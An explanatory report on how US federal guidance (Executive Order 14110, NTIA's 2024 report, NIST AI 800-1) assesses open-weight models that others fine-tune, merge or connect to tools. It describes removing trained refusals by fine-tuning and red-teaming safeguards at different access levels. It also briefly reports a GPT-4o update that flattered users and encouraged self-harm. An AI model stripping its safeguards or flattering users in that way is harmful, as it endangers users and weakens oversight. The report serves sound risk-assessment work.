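# How United States guidance and state law assess open-weight AI models that others may modify

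## Why does later modification matter when a model's weights are public?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numerical parameters set by training, anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Most people instead use AI by sending requests to a model on a company's servers, and the company decides who has access and what to filter out. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model, combine it with another, attach it to software and pass the result on. The model people use may therefore differ from the one the developer tested before release. American federal agencies took up this problem in 2023, and state legislatures did so soon afterwards. The possibility of later modification affects how developers should test a model and how to judge its marginal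 risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what a stated baseline already makes possible.

### What a downloader can do

A language model's weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how it calculates a reply to a prompt. The larger of OpenAI's two open models has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 61 gibibytes, and training it took 2.1 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Anyone who downloads the file can start with the trained model instead of repeating that work. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, wrote in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that customizing a trained model typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new one, and that the gap will probably widen.

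Fine-tuning is further training on new data, and it changes the weights. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) explains that quantization stores the weights with less numerical precision so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. OpenAI itself quantized most of gpt-oss before release, which is why the smaller version runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Merging and quantization need no new data. In tool integration, the downloader leaves the weights unchanged and connects the model to a search engine, a program that executes code, or an agent program that lets it work through a task in many steps.

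All this can happen on the downloader's own computers, where the developer cannot see it. That privacy is a large part of the appeal for a hospital or bank with confidential records, but it also hides misuse from the developer.

Customers can modify hosted models too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists fine-tuning a hosted model through a programming interface as one level of access, with GPT-5 as the example, and customers can also connect hosted models to tools. But the data passes through the host's servers, so the host can screen it or mix safety-promoting examples into a customer's fine-tuning run. NTIA found that neither measure works reliably once the weights are public.

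Modified versions are also shared widely. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, indexed 1.86 million models when researchers mapped it for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025); a single IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 documented derivatives. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that the platform had 2.9 million repositories by July 2026 and cites a measurement that more than 60% of its models do not document a parent model. A person who uses one of these often cannot tell which original it came from, or whether any release-time assessment (the testing and risk judgement a developer makes before publishing) applies to it. These counts also leave out tool integration, such as connecting a model to a terminal and a browser, because that does not create a new model entry. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), for instance, treated a model as derived if someone took another model's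 weights and then trained, quantized or merged them.

### Removing safeguards, adding capability

Modification can remove a model's safeguards, add capability through training, or add capability through tools without training. Testers need to distinguish these changes because a test that detects one can easily miss another.

One safeguard against misuse, a model's trained refusal of harmful requests, is stored in its weights, and further training can weaken it even when nobody intends that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets has degraded safety training. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service transcripts, for instance, may end up with one that handles refunds better but refuses harmful requests less often. The model would have learned nothing dangerous from the transcripts,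 but it would help more people with harmful tasks it could already do.

Further training can give a model capabilities that the original lacked or had only weakly. As a harmless example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on a general-knowledge exam professionally translated into 14 languages, and at its highest reasoning setting the model scored 85.9% in Spanish and 62.4% in Yoruba. A developer could fine-tune it on Yoruba text to narrow that gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists under-resourced minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking among the uses for which downstream developers can fine-tune open-weight models. But the Yoruba score does not show how much a few weeks of extra training would raise it, and a low score on a dangerous task has the same limitation.

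Tools can improve a model's performance without changing its weights. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to use a browser and a Python interpreter, and ran it on the same benchmarks with and without tools at several levels of reasoning effort. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Low effort, no tools | Low effort, tools | High effort, no tools | High effort, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
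| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.4 | 72.9 | 92.5 | 97.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.1 | 68.1 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5.2 | 9.1 | 14.9 | 19.0 |

The gain from tools depends heavily on the task. It is more than 22 points in mathematics at low effort, but about one point in graduate-level science. Tools lowered the score in one case, where access to a terminal reduced the smaller gpt-oss model's competitive-programming rating at low effort from 1366 to 1251. OpenAI had already trained both models to use tools, so "no training" here means only that the downloader did none.

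A newer test, *JFinBench* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It gave models questions from Japanese financial certification exams, first without tools and then with a terminal and web access. Every model improved with tools, and GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, gained 29.9 points. One model answered a question it had failed without tools after looking up the statutes in force on the exam's reference date in the government's database. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best proprietary model shrank from 12.4 points to 4.4. On these exams, testing the models only without tools would therefore have underrated the open ones more than the closed ones. Knowledge in the weights still mattered, since the models that did better without tools mostly did better with them too.

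Not everyone can make such changes to the largest models. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning a frontier open-weight model takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they expect the risk of deliberate misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But once someone has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the result, others can use it without knowing how to train a model, though they still need the hardware to run it.

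### What disappears at release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists several safeguards available to a company that hosts a model: input and output filters, customer identity checks, monitoring for misuse, and enforcement of the rules of use, which can include closing an account. These all depend on the company's servers. Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can choose not to run it. The developer can't monitor use or ban accounts, because a downloader has no account and sends the developer no traffic.

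When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it warned that developers and businesses would in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted products. It published a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems that used gpt-oss.

Trained refusals are part of the downloaded weights, so changing the weights can remove them. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make this laborious. At present, it does not take much work. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the leading methods for making a model resist retraining withstand several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning (a step is one round of updates to the weights).

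A developer also cannot recall a model once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a model from its own site, which makes it harder for casual users to get, but people who kept copies can post them again. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that NTIA describes as designed to evade control by any one party.

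Repairs face the same difficulty, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional", meaning that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the decision. Authorities have some leverage over large and heavily used models, since these tend to run in commercial data centres that can be sent takedown requests, but they can do little about smaller models.

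Assessment before release matters much more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because a host that finds a problem later can still add filters, patch the model or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model has to find problems before release, including those that could appear in modified versions others have not made yet.

### The definition in Executive Order 14110

American policy considered later modification from the start. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that his successor rescinded it on January 20, 2025. The order introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning from raw data without human-written labels), has at least tens of billions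 of parameters, and has a wide range of possible uses. The model must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, such as substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws, or evading human control through deception.

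A model qualifies if it exhibits the dangerous performance or "could be easily modified to exhibit" it. A low score on an unmodified open-weight model therefore does not settle whether it qualifies. The assessment also has to consider how the model would score after changes that are easy to make.

The order's definitions section covers 33 terms, including "floating-point operation", but does not define "easy". It also sets no limit on the money, skill or time that an easy modification may take. How easy a model is to modify also changes over time. When NTIA opened its public consultation with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (Federal Register, 2024), it pointed to the "continually shrinking amount of compute" that fine-tuning requires. A model that was hard to modify when it was released could therefore come under the definition later,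 even if no one had changed it.

The order's wording also leaves it unclear whether "modified" includes adding tools. The order defines an AI model as a component of an information system, and an AI system as any software, tool or application that operates at least partly by means of AI. On a strict reading, someone who gives a model access to a terminal has changed the system but not the model. A looser reading would count the terminal as a modification, because the definition containing "modified" is based on performance at tasks, which tools can improve considerably.

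The other phrase, at the end of the definition, concerns safeguards. A model still counts if its developer supplies it with "technical safeguards" meant to keep users from using the unsafe capabilities. So a developer cannot argue that its model falls outside the definition because the model refuses unsafe requests.

Three large general-purpose models could all fail to help with a dangerous task as released, yet the definition would not treat them all the same way. The first can do the task but has learned to refuse. The definition covers it because the refusal does not count. The second cannot do the task but could learn it through a cheap round of fine-tuning, so it is also covered. The third is not covered because it could not learn the task without a major effort. Testing the released models only by asking for help would not reveal these differences.

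The rest of the order fits this reading. It calls for testing that makes AI systems resilient against "misuse or dangerous modifications". Its section on widely available weights lists the removal of safeguards as a security risk and directs the Commerce Department to consult the public about people who fine-tune such models or remove their safeguards. NTIA then copied the order's definition, including the sentence on safeguards, into the glossary of its own report. Both texts therefore start from the model as others might modify it rather than as it was released.

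The one exception was the parameter count, which measures only a model's size. NTIA conceded that many highly capable open models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside its remit, no matter how easily someone could modify them.

The main American documents and laws on the subject are these, with the fate of each state bill in brackets:

- October 30, 2023: Executive Order 14110
- February 26, 2024: NTIA's request for comment on open weights
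- July 2024: NTIA's report on open weights
- July 2024: NIST AI 800-1, first public draft
- September 2024: California's Senate Bill 1047 (vetoed)
- January 2025: NIST AI 800-1, second public draft
- September 2025: California's Senate Bill 53 (signed)
- December 2025: New York's RAISE Act (signed)

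## What did the NTIA's 2024 report conclude about open weights?

In section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110, President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to consult industry, academics and civil society about dual-use foundation models whose weights anyone can download, and to send him a report with policy recommendations. NTIA, which is part of the Commerce Department, opened the consultation in February 2024, received 332 comments and held two public events. It published the report on July 30, 2024, nine months after Biden signed the order.

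NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to show that restrictions would never be right. It counted only marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models, other technologies and already published open models. It could not tell on that measure whether open weights did more harm than good. In a fact sheet published the same day as the report, NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the weights of "currently available systems".

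NTIA weighed three policies: restriction, a hands-off approach, and monitoring. Restricting some classes of model might keep tools trained on biological data away from people who want weapons, but it would also shut out safety researchers, might drive talent and money abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. A hands-off policy would burden developers least but leave the government less able to understand the risks. NTIA chose monitoring, partly because a ban would cut off research that could show whether a ban was needed. It admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks, and that bad monitoring would cost money without reducing them much.

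### Fine-tuning

NTIA listed customization first among the consequences of publishing weights. It warned that people who fine-tune away a model's safeguards can share the modified model, which limits how effective safeguards can be. It noted that people also get around the safeguards of closed models, either with cleverly written prompts or by fine-tuning through the company's interface. For cyber operations, though, it thought modifying an open model might be more feasible than getting around a closed model's safeguards.

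The report was more tentative about whether fine-tuning adds dangerous capabilities. Fine-tuning a language model on specialist data might increase the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fine-tuning on cyber tasks might help attackers, especially those who operate often enough to have good training data and somewhere to experiment. This cyber risk is narrower, at least at first, than the risk from removing a model's refusals, because the attackers who gain most are already skilled, while a model without refusals helps anyone who downloads it. NTIA left open how the risk of augmenting open models compares with that of jailbreaking future closed ones, and how the model's size and the user's expertise affect the comparison.

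The clearest harm from modification that NTIA described was sexual images of real people made without their consent, along with child sexual abuse material. People could make both at little or no cost with an open image model and a set of pictures. But the models they used were far too small to meet the order's definition.

Some of the benefits the report describes also come from fine-tuning. A company that builds a therapy chatbot on an open model can add filters for harmful mental-health content that the original developer might never have considered.

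NTIA's assessment of what models could do dates from July 2024, when it wrote that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has since measured large gains. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Models first matched the experts on the open-ended questions in 2024, and AISI found that they later exceeded that baseline by up to 60%.

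These results make it much harder to assume that a model has nothing to add, but they don't directly refute NTIA's sentence. They compare a model with an expert, while NTIA compared a person using a model with a person using the web. AISI's figures are for the best models it tested, most of them closed, but open models have also had time to pass the 2024 level.

### Tools and agents

NTIA wrote far less about tools. It suggested that the government track technical indicators of risk, such as multimodal capabilities (handling images or sound as well as text) and "the ability of AI agents to manipulate the external environment". It also mentioned agents briefly when discussing military risks. The fullest discussion is in an endnote about models that escape human control. There it observed that people can run open models with more permissions, and in other settings, than the developer intended.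 It also judged that the agents of 2024 could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own and that it was too early to discuss the risk in depth.

That judgement was reasonable when researchers were still trying to get agents to book flights. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 5% of the hour-long software tasks that AISI used, and they later completed more than 40%. Open models have made similar progress. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models in a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The simulation had no active defenders, so a well-protected real network would be harder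 to attack.

An indicator of what agents can do is also hard to define for open models. The person who downloads the weights chooses the agent's tools and permissions, so a test score means little unless the testers state which ones they supplied.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA proposed a three-step monitoring program that would begin with collecting evidence. The government would standardize and encourage audits, including audits of closed models, and require them where it had the authority. NTIA expected open models to reach capabilities similar to those of closed models later, so testing the best closed models would give early warning. The government would also do its own research and pay for outside research on the models and their downstream uses.

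As part of this step, NTIA called for criteria to decide which models need testing before anyone publishes their weights. It wanted the evaluation done "with the complete spectrum of model uses in mind", from the developer's own deployment to distribution on hosting platforms and particular business uses. Since hosting platforms carry many modified versions and businesses often fine-tune models, a broad reading would include modification in the test. But NTIA did not say so, and its list of uses does not include deliberately removing safeguards. It also left the government to write the criteria.

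The second step was to evaluate the evidence. Officials would measure how far open models trail closed ones, hire people who could interpret the results, and develop better definitions than the parameter count. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, although only the larger model met the order's size requirement. It offered ten factors to consider instead:

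- parameters
- training compute
- training data
- architecture and training methods
- versatility
- specific dangerous uses
- number of users
- unplanned abilities
- measured capabilities
- types of information the model handles

NTIA did not mean the list to be complete, but leaving out ease of modification is odd, since the order had made it part of the definition.

The third step was to act once marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. The government could ban all public access to a class of models, allow only hosted access, limit weights to approved users, or make platforms remove restricted weights. NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before any such restriction. Where restrictions were unjustified or unlawful, officials could use other measures, such as controls on dangerous materials, better filters against phishing emails or stronger defences for threatened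 systems.

### The appendix's weapon example

An appendix applies the method to the risk that AI models increase the number of people who could make a weapon. NTIA meant this example to show how officials might decide, and did not propose real thresholds.

Evaluators would first establish how much specialist knowledge a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, from a doctorate down to an average adult's knowledge, and then where the person could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. To find out, they would start by red-teaming leading open and closed models, probing them as an attacker would, and subject experts would judge how much the models helped. The two answers lead to one cell in a grid of possible responses. "Models" below means restricting open weights and access to closed models for certain classes of model, "materials" means restricting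 physical supplies, and "fine-tuning controls" means security checks on customers who fine-tune closed models with, for example, biological data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning controls |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
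| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Later modification can move a model to a different cell of the grid. Suppose the materials are heavily regulated and evaluators find a new open model useful only to people with a specialist master's degree. The recommended response in the grid is to do nothing. Six months later, somebody fine-tunes the model on laboratory manuals, and a hobbyist can now follow its instructions. The recommended response changes to restricting models, but people already have copies of both versions. Evaluators could have avoided this by fine-tuning the model themselves before choosing a column, but NTIA's instructions do not mention this step.

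The grid's fine-tuning controls would not help either, because they apply only to closed models.

### The policymaking runway

Monitoring works only if the government has time to respond to a warning. NTIA called this time the "policymaking runway", which runs from when leading closed models gain a capability to when open-weight models gain it. Because nobody can recall published weights, restrictions would have to come before open-weight models caught up. In 2024, NTIA expected that to happen "within months or years".

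*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. The first to do so was Meta's largest Llama 3, released in the same month as NTIA's report. The lag then shortened. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, followed four months later.

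Several groups now publish estimates. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmark results into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses that index for cyber skills alone. AISI compared models on 70 short cyber tasks and in simulated networks. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* covers an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted back from the day each model's weights became public to the first publicly available closed model with the same score.

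| Source | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | Cyber, software, mathematics, science, abstract reasoning | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months behind US models |
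| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek presented V4-Pro as roughly level with the US models of the day, while CAISI placed it closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5. Raschka puts the big Llama model of 2024 only 71 days behind, compared with more than a year on WeirdML. It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's gap on cyber has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025, whereas Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months on its general index. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gave reasons why Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, including tighter American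 chip rules and new defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs.

Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public with private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, although private testers sometimes use outside hosts that run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap in their results. Hardware also limits which open models people can run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the best open model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top of a general index, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so the lag for a person with one processor is longer than the headline figure.

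Modification can narrow the lag between open and closed models. The estimates in the table are for models as their developers released them, and AISI said it had probably underrated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. A downloader can make that effort. In November 2026 an Israeli company, A Security, ran several models inside its own system of four cooperating agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted software flaws in each run, and that none of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI did better. The test is weak evidence about the frontier as a whole, because A Security was testing its own product and included no Anthropic model. But it suggests that with the right tools the lag on a particular task can disappear.

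If open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, a government that monitors first and restricts later has little time to act. NTIA published its report five months after its request for comment and nine months after the executive order, and the report only made a recommendation. If a closed model crossed a danger threshold in January, an open model four months behind would cross it in May, and one eight months behind in September. An inquiry that started in January and also took nine months would report in October. Officials could restrict open models in time only if they had already agreed on the threshold, the response and the legal authority. Testing closed models before launch would give them some more time, since, as Raschka notes, companies may reach a given score privately before the public sees it.

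The delay is more useful for defence. AISI treats it as time for organizations with access to the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Many of these fixes can be made without new laws.

American restrictions would also reach fewer of the leading open models than they would have in 2024. NTIA wrote then that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, and it warned that restrictions would depend in significant part on international agreement. By December 2026 the leading open model was Chinese, and the best American one was about three months behind it on Raschka's measure. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that some Trump administration officials wanted to put Chinese developers on trade blacklists or warn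 American companies against their models. Such measures may slow adoption of these models in the United States, but they would not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights.

### Evidence that arrives after release

NTIA acknowledged that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the models it would cover. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so their results provide a baseline for comparison with the next model but don't measure that model itself. NTIA expected this to continue unless research and monitoring improved.

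Closed models give officials some early warning of what open models will be able to do. If the best closed model can plan an attack on a network, officials can expect open models to do the same within months. This works poorly for capabilities that someone adds to an open model later, because a laboratory or military that fine-tunes the model on its own confidential data may create an ability that no closed model had first. NTIA named models trained on confidential or carefully selected weapons-related data as a future risk.

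The agency wanted significant evidence before restricting open weights, so release was the default while that evidence was missing. This was defensible in 2024, because the harms the agency feared most were still speculative and restrictions would have immediately hindered research and competition. The default becomes harder to defend as models become more capable, because a mistaken release does more harm and still cannot be reversed.

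In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3 but before it published the weights, AISI said it would run its cyber tests once the weights were public. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and CAISI also evaluated the model jointly. They found it well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. Testing before release was the part of NTIA's plan that could have produced such findings while a developer could still act on them.

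## What does NIST's misuse guidance tell developers to test before release?

NTIA wanted the government to decide which models need testing before anyone publishes their weights, but it did not design any tests. The US AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, was meanwhile writing advice for developers. The fuller version of that advice is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of AI 800-1. It recommends that developers fine-tune a model, test it with tools, and consider what an attacker could do with the weights, but developers must decide how much of this is enough.

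The guidance is voluntary and covers only deliberate misuse that harms public safety or national security, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and sexual images of children. It uses Executive Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model, so it also covers a harmless model that someone could easily make dangerous. NIST wrote mainly for the company that first develops a model, because that company knows the most about the model's design and controls how it first reaches other people.

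### The seven objectives

NIST sets seven objectives for a developer:

1. Identify potential misuse risk: before training, work out who might misuse the model, how, and with what effect.
2. Plan to manage the risk: match each expected capability to safeguards and allow time for testing.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.
4. Measure misuse risk: test what the model can do and whether people can get around its safeguards.
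5. Mitigate the risk before deployment: add safeguards, judge the remaining risk, and choose how to release.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse after release.
7. Disclose how the company manages misuse risk.

Each objective has numbered practices, and each practice has recommendations and a list of records that would show whether the developer followed it. Developers can use other practices, but NIST suggests that they explain why those practices work at least as well.

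The third objective is relevant even to a company that plans to publish its weights, because the company has to keep them secure until it knows whether publication is safe. Its testers may also create versions more dangerous than the one it intends to release, and it should keep those secure permanently.

Downstream developers get much less advice. NIST suggests they start from what the original developer tells them, use the rest of the guidance if necessary, and pay particular attention to the fifth and sixth objectives. It does not single out the fourth, on measurement. This omission is a weakness because a firm that fine-tunes a model on specialist data may be the only one that knows a new capability needs testing.

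### Practice 4.1: getting the best out of the model

Practice 4.1 covers capability tests before deployment. NIST recommends that testers maximize the model's score by adjusting prompts, improving the scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps), fine-tuning the model, or using other means. It also recommends testing during training, after training, and once the model is part of a downstream system or interface.

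This advice applies to every model, but it matters more for open-weight ones because anyone who downloads the weights can do whatever the testers did. The highest-scoring version in testing therefore shows what people outside the developer could soon have.

NIST does not specify whether testers should fine-tune only to remove refusals or also to add capability. Either kind of fine-tuning can raise the score, and a developer that only removed refusals could reasonably claim to have followed the recommendation.

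Attackers may also have more time and money than the testers, and NIST recommends that developers account for this gap when they interpret the results. If two engineers spend three weeks improving a model's score, their result is a lower estimate of what a foreign intelligence service could achieve with thirty people and a year. NIST gives no method for calculating how much more the service could achieve.

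Another recommendation could undermine the advice to maximize the score. NIST suggests that developers save money by starting with cheap, automated tests, which may show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and moving to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. A developer could give the unmodified model a quick test, see a low score, and stop without testing a fine-tuned version. For an open-weight model, it would be safer to fine-tune first and give the cheap test to the strongest version.

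The developer should then record the tasks, results and method in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. For a fine-tuned version, the record would have to include the training data and the amount of training, although NIST does not list training settings among its examples of what to record.

### Practice 4.2: attacking the safeguards

Practice 4.2 covers red-teaming a model's safeguards. NIST recommends giving the red team a clear goal, adequate resources, and at least as much information as an attacker would have. If the team is still weaker than a likely attacker, the developer can give it more access to the model or divide a hard task into easier parts.

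NIST recommends considering every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited programming interface to the code and weights themselves, and finding the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. That level can determine how a company should release a model. Suppose a red team spends a month on the hosted version without getting a working attack program. It then receives the weights, trains the model to stop refusing, and produces a working program in two days. The company might reasonably host this model, but if it published the weights, every attacker would have the access that the red team needed. If the team had failed even with the weights, the company would have some evidence that the model could not do the task.

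NIST also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a downstream system. For an open-weight model, the result without safeguards is more informative, because people who download the model can remove its refusals. The test with safeguards is still useful if the team records how much time and money it took to remove them. Safeguards that take an afternoon to remove would hardly delay an attacker, but several months of work might deter many people.

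The developer should also consider what information about bypassing the safeguards may become public and how quickly it could fix a reported flaw, though a fix does little once the weights are public.

### The test environments in Appendix C

A model's score depends on what testers let it use. NIST describes six kinds of test environment in Appendix C.

| Environment | What the testers provide | Example |
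|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Fixed prompts | A public benchmark such as GPQA |
| Questions with tools | Prompts and relevant software | Biology questions with bioinformatics programs |
| Computer environment | A task, a command line and other ordinary system tools | Breaking into a remote server |
| Human interaction | A person who exchanges messages with the model | A biosecurity expert who plays a malicious user and grades the replies |
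| Physical environment | Real equipment, or a person who follows the model's instructions | A laboratory procedure whose result the testers check |
| Simulated environment | A virtual substitute for equipment or people | Laboratory guidance in virtual reality |

The second and third environments cover much of what a downloader can do without training the model further. A model that cannot describe a software flaw when asked once may find it if it can run the program, read the error message and try again. NIST notes that including tools in testing may better indicate how a system would perform in realistic conditions.

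Appendix C also covers "uplift studies", which measure how well people do a task with a model's help. NIST gives the example of novices who use a model to carry out and troubleshoot laboratory work. It argues that this is the only directly meaningful test for some tasks, because nobody can neatly separate the person's contribution from the model's.

Many misuse tasks are too dangerous to test directly. Testers can use a harmless substitute, such as making a safe biological agent with similar properties to a dangerous one, or test only one difficult step. They can also use a much easier task, because a model that cannot find a flaw in a short piece of code is unlikely to find one in a large program. That reasoning is weaker for an open-weight model unless the testers have tried to improve the model, since a few days of fine-tuning might let it pass the easy test.

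### Chemical and biological misuse

Appendix D, which applies the guidance to chemical and biological weapons, gives more detail about tools. NIST suggests that testers give the model the tools a human expert would use, including literature search, bioinformatics software and connections to laboratory equipment. They could also add a sandboxed copy of a commercial DNA-ordering service, specialized biological models for safe tasks, a searchable library of reference documents, or more computing time for longer reasoning or repeated attempts. In pilot studies by the American and British AI safety institutes, models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run Python and bioinformatics packages.

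NIST expects users to find improvements and tools that testers did not think of. It suggests that developers consider this when interpreting results, and perhaps forecast how performance will improve as tools and agent programs get better. If different set-ups give conflicting results, it recommends erring on the side of caution.

The guidance discusses fine-tuning mainly when it describes attackers. NIST suggests assessing whether an attacker could fine-tune a model on private data, build tools for it, steal its weights or get around its safeguards. It gives three example profiles of non-government attackers: an organized violent group with some funding, a person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. These profiles are harder to assess separately once weights are public, because a trained biologist can fine-tune a model and upload it for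 a lone actor to download. The developer would therefore have to consider how much the biologist's version could help the lone actor.

Appendix D also describes a method that NIST considers especially useful for organizations with few resources. If researchers have already tested a model in a laboratory study, a developer can compare its own model with that one on ordinary questions and treat a much lower score for its own model as evidence of lower risk. But if the tested model is closed and the developer's model is open, the developer needs to fine-tune its own model before comparing them, because other people will be able to fine-tune it too.

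### Cyber misuse

NIST gives its clearest instructions on elicitation in Appendix E, which covers cyberattacks. Testers prepare two similar sets of tasks. They use one, the development set, to try different prompts and agent programs, read transcripts of the failures and fix the causes. They keep the other for the final test, so that the score doesn't reflect practice on the same problems.

The model's tools might include a debugger, a web browser, a file editor, a code interpreter and a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into something like its source code. NIST suggests reading the transcripts to see which tools the model tried to use, and installing any that were missing. Testers can also record the computing cost of each run, to see whether an attacker would be willing to pay it.

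After a model's release, attackers and security specialists will all experiment with it and share what works. NIST writes that evaluators "cannot realistically recreate this decentralized development process" in a test with a deadline, and that the field still needs better ways to estimate how much difference this makes. In the meantime, developers can use evidence to estimate how much the model will improve after release and add that to their assessment. The estimate may need to be larger for a new kind of model, because existing agent programs may not suit it.

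Appendices D and E give little guidance to a developer that wants to publish its weights. Much of their advice on safeguards assumes that a company hosts the model, verifies its users and monitors their use. NIST writes that basic access restrictions and user verification can manage many chemical and biological risks by keeping out unsophisticated attackers, but these measures do not work for a model that anyone can download. NIST's warning about fine-tuning a model on dangerous data left out of its training concerns attackers who steal the weights, although someone could do the same with published weights.

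### Filtering, resistant training and staged release

Appendix B lists possible safeguards, some of which can work for open weights because they change the model itself. A developer can filter the training data, for instance by removing biological sequence data, to keep the model from learning certain information. It can also train the model so that its safeguards are harder to remove through later fine-tuning, or try to remove harmful information the model has already learned. NIST warns that safeguards vary widely in effectiveness and that developers need evidence before relying on them.

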